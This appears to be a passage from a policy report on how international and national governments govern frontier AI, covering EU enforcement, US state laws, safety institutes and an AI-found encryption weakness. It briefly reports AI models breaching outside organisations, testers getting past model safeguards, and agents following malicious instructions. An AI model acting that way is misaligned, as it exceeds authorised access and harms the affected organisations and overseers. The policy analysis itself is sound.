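The EU's rules have the strongest penalties. Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand information, get access to models for testing, order a company to reduce risks and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). A Commission spokesman said in September that the office could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

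The EU has delayed part of its AI Act. Rules for "high-risk" uses of AI were due to apply from August 2026, but will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 where the AI is built into a product such as a medical device. The National Law Review notes that the duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 and it became law eight months later, in July 2026, much faster than the Act itself, which took years to pass.

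The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The European Commission still describes technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice".

The American state laws mostly require transparency. California, New York and Illinois all require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Companies write their own safety plans and report on them. From 2028, Illinois will also require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a step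 from transparency to verification. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists rules on the auditors' competence and conflicts of interest and on publishing their reports. Employees can also report concerns anonymously, and the company must update them each month on its response.

The auditors will check whether a company keeps to its own standards, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. A developer with a lax plan could pass by following it. The fines are also small. A first violation costs at most $1 million, and later ones at most $3 million, according to Latham & Watkins. For a company with $20 billion in worldwide revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million.

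The federal government may stop the states from going further. In December 2025 Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by the developer xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Pillsbury also reports that members of both parties have circulated a draft federal bill that would temporarily override some state laws.

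China has regulated public AI services since August 2023, under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities before launch. The measures deal largely with a model's output. They prohibit content that undermines state power or national unity, for instance, and also cover discrimination, privacy and the legality of training data. Chinese officials thus have a compulsory check before release, which the United States officially lacks. But they designed the check to control information, and it doesn't require a developer to show that people could keep control of a more capable system. The measures also exempt companies and research institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China.

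### Where national power runs out

A state's authority mostly ends at its border. In October the European Commission disclosed that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. An OpenAI model had breached Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had got into three outside organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Act covers models that companies place on the European market, and the OpenAI model was still unreleased. European officials can fine a company that sells in Europe, but they can't inspect a laboratory in California without American cooperation. An international agreement could give them that access, but it wouldn't cover laboratories in countries that stayed out.

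Developers can also work abroad, as Chinese companies do when they rent chips in foreign data centres. R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours light regulation, argues that export controls work only on physical goods that can be tracked, and a model's weights are just a file. People can move as well. Rozenshtein warns that barring foreign employees from their own company's models would lock out some of the researchers needed to fix a safety problem and make it very hard to recruit foreign talent. An agreement would solve this only as far as the countries with spare chips and laboratories joined it.

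Fear of falling behind can weaken a country's AI rules before they are adopted. Trump was due to sign his executive order on 21 May, but the White House postponed the ceremony over worries about American competitiveness. When he signed it in private twelve days later, the government's time to review a model had shrunk from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. CGTN reports that Sacks had objected to the order because of the race with China, which surprised White House staff who thought he supported it. The review was voluntary and would have delayed a release by 90 days at most. If that was too much to risk, no American government is likely to impose a long pause alone.

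This is the limit an international agreement is best suited to remove, because a rival that accepts the same delay gains no advantage, provided each side can check that the other is complying.

Regulators also know less than the companies they regulate. The dispute over Fable was mainly about a technical question, how much the Amazon researchers' method added to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic had the model, the records and most of the people who could answer it. Anthropic said the government's own testers agreed that the company's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. In Europe, the AI Office has the legal right to ask such questions but may not have the staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models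 by 2030.

An international body would have the same problem and could make it worse, since it would depend on governments that may not pass on what their companies tell them. Small countries might still gain, because a government with three AI specialists would learn more from a shared inspectorate than from anything it could set up itself.

Finally, a government may want the technology for its own power. The US Department of Defense buys AI for classified systems. After a contract dispute with Anthropic early in 2026, it tried to designate the company a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated when the export controls arrived in June. This doesn't prove that the controls were a punishment, but outsiders could not easily tell a safety decision from a grudge when the same administration was Anthropic's regulator, a potential customer and its opponent in court. The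 Center for American Progress imagines a president secretly giving one party early access to the best models before an election. Allies have similar ambitions. After the cut-off, Britain's AI minister called AI capability the central question for the country's defence.

Few treaties would remove that temptation. States usually exempt their armed forces, as they did in the Council of Europe's convention, and two governments could agree to restrain their companies while both continued secret military programmes. Domestic law has one advantage over a treaty, because a court or legislature can sometimes overrule a president, whereas no international court could compel the United States or China to open a military laboratory.

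### What voters want

Public opinion gives governments more room to act than they have used. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in all five. It also cited a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

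These questions measure worry, and people who are worried may not support an international agreement. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want a treaty, a national law or fewer chatbots at work. The answers could also change if the question mentioned a drawback, such as losing a useful model or letting China take the lead. Asking about binding limits that both countries would accept and inspect would be much more informative than asking again about general concern.

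Legislators' votes are a better guide because they were cast on an actual law. SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to anintent.pages.dev, which credits NBC News. But the legislators were asking a few companies based elsewhere to pay for an audit, which costs Illinois voters almost nothing, while a limit on development would cost a good deal more.

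### Whether one or two countries would be enough

Some of the work of governing frontier AI may not need international institutions, because so few companies build it. The Center for American Progress counts only three with a clear lead, all of them American, so one American statute could bind them all. American power over these companies already reaches abroad. When the June order went out as a letter to a single company, hospitals in Britain lost access to a model the same night. If American law required every frontier model to pass a serious test before release, users everywhere would be safer without an international agreement.

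This argument is strong for testing, audits and incident reports, but weaker for anything meant to last. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to share safety test results with the government, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later. A statute would be harder to undo, but Congress hasn't passed one. Foreign governments that relied on American rules could therefore lose them after an American election.

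American law also can't reach Chinese developers, who trail American ones by about seven months on Epoch AI's estimate and publish many of their models' weights. An American rule that kept a dangerous ability off the market would therefore gain the world perhaps seven months, unless China had a similar rule. That is long enough to repair a lot of vulnerable software, but far too short for a pause meant to last until researchers know how to control a much more capable system.

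Two national laws might achieve what one can't. Congress could pass a limit that applies only while China enforces an equivalent one, and China could do the same, without a treaty or a new organisation. Each country already has some of the means to enforce such a limit. Chinese officials assess services before they open to the public, and American officials have now held back two companies' models. But each government would need to know whether the other was enforcing its law inside laboratories and data centres, and neither can use its own police to find out.

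## Collective goods that states have supplied or been asked for

A government can publish a test or a warning without enforcing rules abroad or getting a rival's agreement. Since 2023, several governments have supplied collective goods of this kind, and AI companies and their employees have asked for more.

### Tests, shared science and research money

Britain set up the first AI safety institute in November 2023, building on a task force it had started that spring with £100 million. By 2025 the institute had a budget of about £66 million a year and had changed its name to the AI Security Institute. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) since June 2025. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024.

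Britain paid several times as much here as the United States, its larger ally and the base of most frontier developers, although in the theory of collective goods the state with the most at stake pays the most. The comparison understates the American effort, because other federal agencies also test models. Still, Britain seems to have paid more because it wanted influence over a technology that its own companies don't lead.

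The American and British AI safety institutes have relied heavily on companies' consent. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the American institute test their models before and after release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the public could use them, and published the results. Openly released models can be tested without the developer's consent, since anyone can download them. In September 2025 the American institute, by then renamed CAISI, reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, had an interest in that result, but others could check it on the same model.

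The British institute's most widely useful product may be Inspect, a free program for testing AI models, released in May 2024, that any government can use without asking permission. The institute has also published findings that companies might not have volunteered. In December 2025 it reported that its testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried, although the time this took had risen from minutes to hours between two models released six months apart.

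Nine countries and the European Union formed a network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not a member. For their first joint exercise, members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. They moved on to testing AI agents in 2025 and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science that December. The network makes tests easier to compare, but it can't stop a model's release, and its members haven't agreed on which test result should stop one.

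The International AI Safety Report needed more governments to take part, but each had less to do. Britain commissioned it at the Bletchley summit, and an interim version came out six months later, in May 2024. About 100 experts contributed to the first full report in January 2025, with advice from a panel that 30 countries, including China, had helped nominate. Rival states could take part because the report did not commit them to anything. A second report followed in February 2026.

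Public funding for AI safety is growing from a small base. The British institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under human control, with help from Canada's government, Amazon and Anthropic, among others. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, about a fifth of it from OpenAI. Researchers anywhere can use what the grantees publish. But because part of the money comes from developers, the fund could shrink if one of them has a bad year, or it could avoid supporting research whose findings might be unwelcome to them.

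### The weaknesses in encryption

Warnings are another good that one state can supply to many. In June 2026, a group of allied intelligence agencies told governments and businesses to prepare for AI-powered attacks that could come within months, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

Much of the encryption that protects websites and payments depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. Multiplying two large prime numbers is quick, but recovering them from the product could take today's computers impractically long. Mathematicians have known since the 1990s that a large quantum computer could solve these problems. NIST therefore began an open competition for replacement encryption methods in 2016 and published the first "post-quantum" standards in August 2024. In June 2026, President Trump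 ordered American agencies to finish switching by 2035, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems.

AI made the matter more urgent. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that talks between AI companies and the US government began that summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics of codebreaking. The NSA breaks other countries' codes and protects America's own. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to a summary of the report in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026).

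On Wednesday 2 December, the NSA publicly urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. In a joint statement with two other agencies that day, it disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption in use, but judged that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the call the same day.

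On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Both companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithms or reveal their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Both will move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

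| Who | How they learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| US government | The companies told it privately | Warned the public on 2 December and issued guidance |
| Britain | The United States told it through classified channels | Confirmed the discovery on 3 December and kept its 2030 deadline |
| Germany | No briefing made public | Was still reviewing the claims on 3 December, but urged a rapid switch |
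| European Commission | No briefing made public | Shared the American concern and wanted a faster transition |
| Other countries and the public | Announcements | Can adopt the open standards, without knowing which systems are most exposed |

The British account comes from *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), which quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as calling the discovery new and valid. Whitehouse said questions about who had made it were "for NSA". *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears* (EUalive) reports Germany's position, and *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (Claessens, 2026) reports the Commission's.

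### Fast, because the remedy already existed

If the talks began between June and September, the public warning took roughly three to six months, about as long as governments took to draft and adopt the nuclear warning convention after Chernobyl. Officials in Washington had no accident to react to, but they also didn't need any foreign government's consent. VandeHei's account suggests that the companies' disclosures pushed the NSA to warn the public sooner than the companies had expected.

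The warning was useful mainly because people could act on it. NIST had spent nearly eight years producing replacements for the threatened algorithms, originally to guard against a different danger. Without them, the NSA would have had to choose between keeping quiet and announcing a problem that nobody could fix. A warning that a model had escaped its developer's control would leave governments in a much worse position, because no one has a tested replacement for that control.

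Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind some of the new standards. The attack has no practical consequences today, but Anthropic said it lowers the company's long-term confidence in that mathematics, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The NSA left the new standards unchanged.

The warning also protects only those who act on it. A spy can record encrypted messages now and read them once the encryption can be broken, and the NSA says adversaries are already collecting them. If a hospital that must keep records secret for ten years switches to new encryption at the end of 2030, the NCSC's deadline for the highest-priority systems, the old encryption must hold until the end of 2040 to protect the last records sent with it. Switching in mid-2027, as Anthropic and OpenAI plan to do, would bring that date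 forward to mid-2037.

Some users will get post-quantum encryption with almost no effort. Whitehouse said that it already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic, and that people who use reputable services and keep automatic updates on will get the rest without asking. Someone in Nairobi with the same phone and browser should get the same protection. So although governments supplied the warning and the standard, much of the benefit reaches other countries through private companies' software updates. Older equipment in power stations, banks and ministries is harder to protect, because its owners may have to find the vulnerable parts and pay to replace them. These owners would also benefit most from knowing which weakness to fix first.

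### Relying on goodwill and on Washington

The companies appear to have reported the weaknesses by choice. The American state laws on frontier AI require reports of serious safety incidents, and a mathematical discovery in a laboratory may not count as one. The companies had selfish reasons to report them, since their own systems use the same encryption and another laboratory could make the same discovery. A developer that worked for a hostile government, or that found a flaw only in its competitors' products, would have less reason to report it.

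Anthropic had been more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and a new attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing the details put few people at risk. The December weaknesses did affect such systems, so the companies had a good reason for secrecy, but that secrecy left everyone else dependent on the people who had been briefed.

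The NSA has a conflict of interest, because a weakness that endangers American banks could also help it read foreign messages. Suppose keeping a weakness secret is worth 5 units a month to an agency, and the country would lose 100 if a rival found it before the country had fixed its systems. Secrecy does more harm than good once the monthly chance of that exceeds 5 percent. The chance is probably rising, because two companies have found weaknesses separately and Chinese models trail American ones by only months. That favours early warnings, as long as the agency gives defence enough weight, but outsiders can't check how it made the decision.

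The privacy and security researcher Soghoian (*Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, 2026) complains that the people who understand the discoveries are sworn to secrecy and would risk losing access to information if they spoke. NIST (2026), which sets the civilian standards, issued a statement on 3 December that named no algorithms. Soghoian found the NSA the most useful source of technical information, even though many cryptographers distrust it. The head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people online to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of older encryption, was vulnerable. The NSA's guidance nevertheless suggests longer RSA keys as a stopgap. Engineers in countries without a briefing had to guess how to interpret this conflicting advice.

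In Brussels, the episode revived the fear caused in June by the US government's order against Anthropic's models. Clark and Roussi (2026) report in *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus* that cybersecurity officials and researchers there worry about having to treat American intelligence agencies as the final judges of whether their own systems are safe. Britain got its information through a long-standing intelligence partnership, which most countries don't have and can't quickly obtain.

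### What the industry asked for

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), employees of frontier AI companies warned about automated AI research and requested a good that no state yet supplies. They asked the US government to back international work on tools, both technical and institutional, for controlling how fast automated AI development advances.

Some reports described the statement as a demand for an immediate slowdown. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story carried by ABC7, said the employees were urging the government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up. The statement says only that society "may need the option to buy time". *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported it more accurately, as a request for tools to slow AI if needed. The difference matters because someone who opposes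 a pause, or hasn't decided, can still support building the means to have one.

The statement had 1,134 signatories at its launch and more than 1,300 later. They include senior staff such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories say they need the government's help because, as in the race models, every company and country is under strong pressure not to slow down alone. They don't specify the tools. Judging by existing proposals, these would probably include ways to check what chips are doing, tests that both sides accept, and rules for when to slow down and when to resume.

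The following month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies called for "collective action" to secure hospitals, water plants and other infrastructure within months, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Countries can do much of that work separately, because a hospital benefits from securing its own computers whatever others do.

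In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI went beyond the July request by slowing some of their own development. But each company chose its own limits and can lift them without anyone's permission. The employees wanted a way for several companies and countries to slow down together and check that the others were doing so.

### Would the companies accept it?

A sceptic could say that companies risk little by requesting this. The Trump administration opposes global rules for AI, so a company's leaders can support an international effort, expect nothing to come of it, and blame governments when their company keeps racing. The December statement from Anthropic and OpenAI gives this view some support. It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Companies could say this about almost any dangerous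 line of research they were asked to pause.

The two positions can be consistent. Finding a weakness in encryption helps defenders who have a replacement ready, while a more capable model that nobody can control has no comparable defensive use. The July statement also asked for an international effort, which would at least try to cover the adversaries in Goldwasser's argument. Still, the companies' support can't be taken for granted. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, suggested a useful test when he commented on the July statement and asked laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved. A company that spends money and staff time on this and opens its data centres to trials shows more commitment than one whose employees only sign a letter.

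### When help becomes control

A government that tests models for everyone's benefit also learns how to stop them. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". He says the administration also asked the companies to pause their codebreaking work, though it is unclear whether all of them did. In *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, the journalist Maura Barrett (2026) writes that the NSA disputes reports that it requested a pause.

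There are sensible reasons for some of this. Publishing a weakness before people have fixed it would help criminals, and intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work. A government also couldn't protect the public well if it could never hold back a dangerous model. But these reasons justify hiding the details of a discovery much more than hiding the rules for reviewing a model. The government could publish the criteria and the numbers of models reviewed and held back without telling anyone how to break a code. It could also let a civilian body such as CAISI make the decision, with the NSA as an adviser, since a civilian body has less to gain from keeping weaknesses secret.

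Countries outside the inner circle complain instead about access. After Washington cut off access to Anthropic's models in June, the European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that Europe was "not a security risk" and called for cooperation on powerful models (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026). She also concluded that Europe needed more technology of its own. A health ministry in a poorer country can expect less access if even an EU official has to argue for it.

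The record is better for goods that their makers publish. Countries that contributed nothing to Inspect, the safety report or the post-quantum standards can still use them. The NCSC posted its advice on the transition, *Cryptographic agility*, on the day it confirmed the discovery, and foreigners can read it too. Outsiders lose out when a good is secret or a government can withhold it, as with classified briefings and access to the best models. Allies could narrow this gap by agreeing in advance which warnings every country's cybersecurity agency will receive at the same time, even if only a few receive the technical details.

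### What came quickly and what has waited

The table compares how long these goods took and whose agreement they needed.

| Good | Time to a first result | Whose agreement it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's safety institute | About 7 months from the task force | Britain's, and companies' for early access to their models |
| International AI Safety Report | 6 months | Governments that nominated advisers |
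| Joint tests by the network | 6 months from the decision to form it | The members' |
| Warning about encryption | Roughly 3 to 6 months from the first talks | The companies' and Washington's |
| Post-quantum standards | Nearly 8 years | No rival's |
| Tools for pacing AI | Requested in July 2026, not yet built | No rival's to develop them, but China's to use them on both sides |

States acted quickly when one government or a few allies could do the work alone and the work was fairly simple. The post-quantum standards show that the second condition matters as much as the first. No rival held NIST back, but cryptographers needed years to propose algorithms and try to break each other's. The tools for pacing AI could take a long time for the same reason, even if the United States and China were on good terms.

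Neither government has to wait for that before starting. The United States could pay for secure processors and data centre trials now, publish the designs and invite Chinese engineers to look for flaws, much as NIST invited foreign cryptographers to attack its candidates. Funding has been small so far. Grants for such processors in 2024 came to less than a sixth of what the Alignment Project later raised. If a programme began in January 2027 and kept to Scher and Thiergart's estimate, engineers could have one version ready to retrofit to existing chips around the end of 2028.
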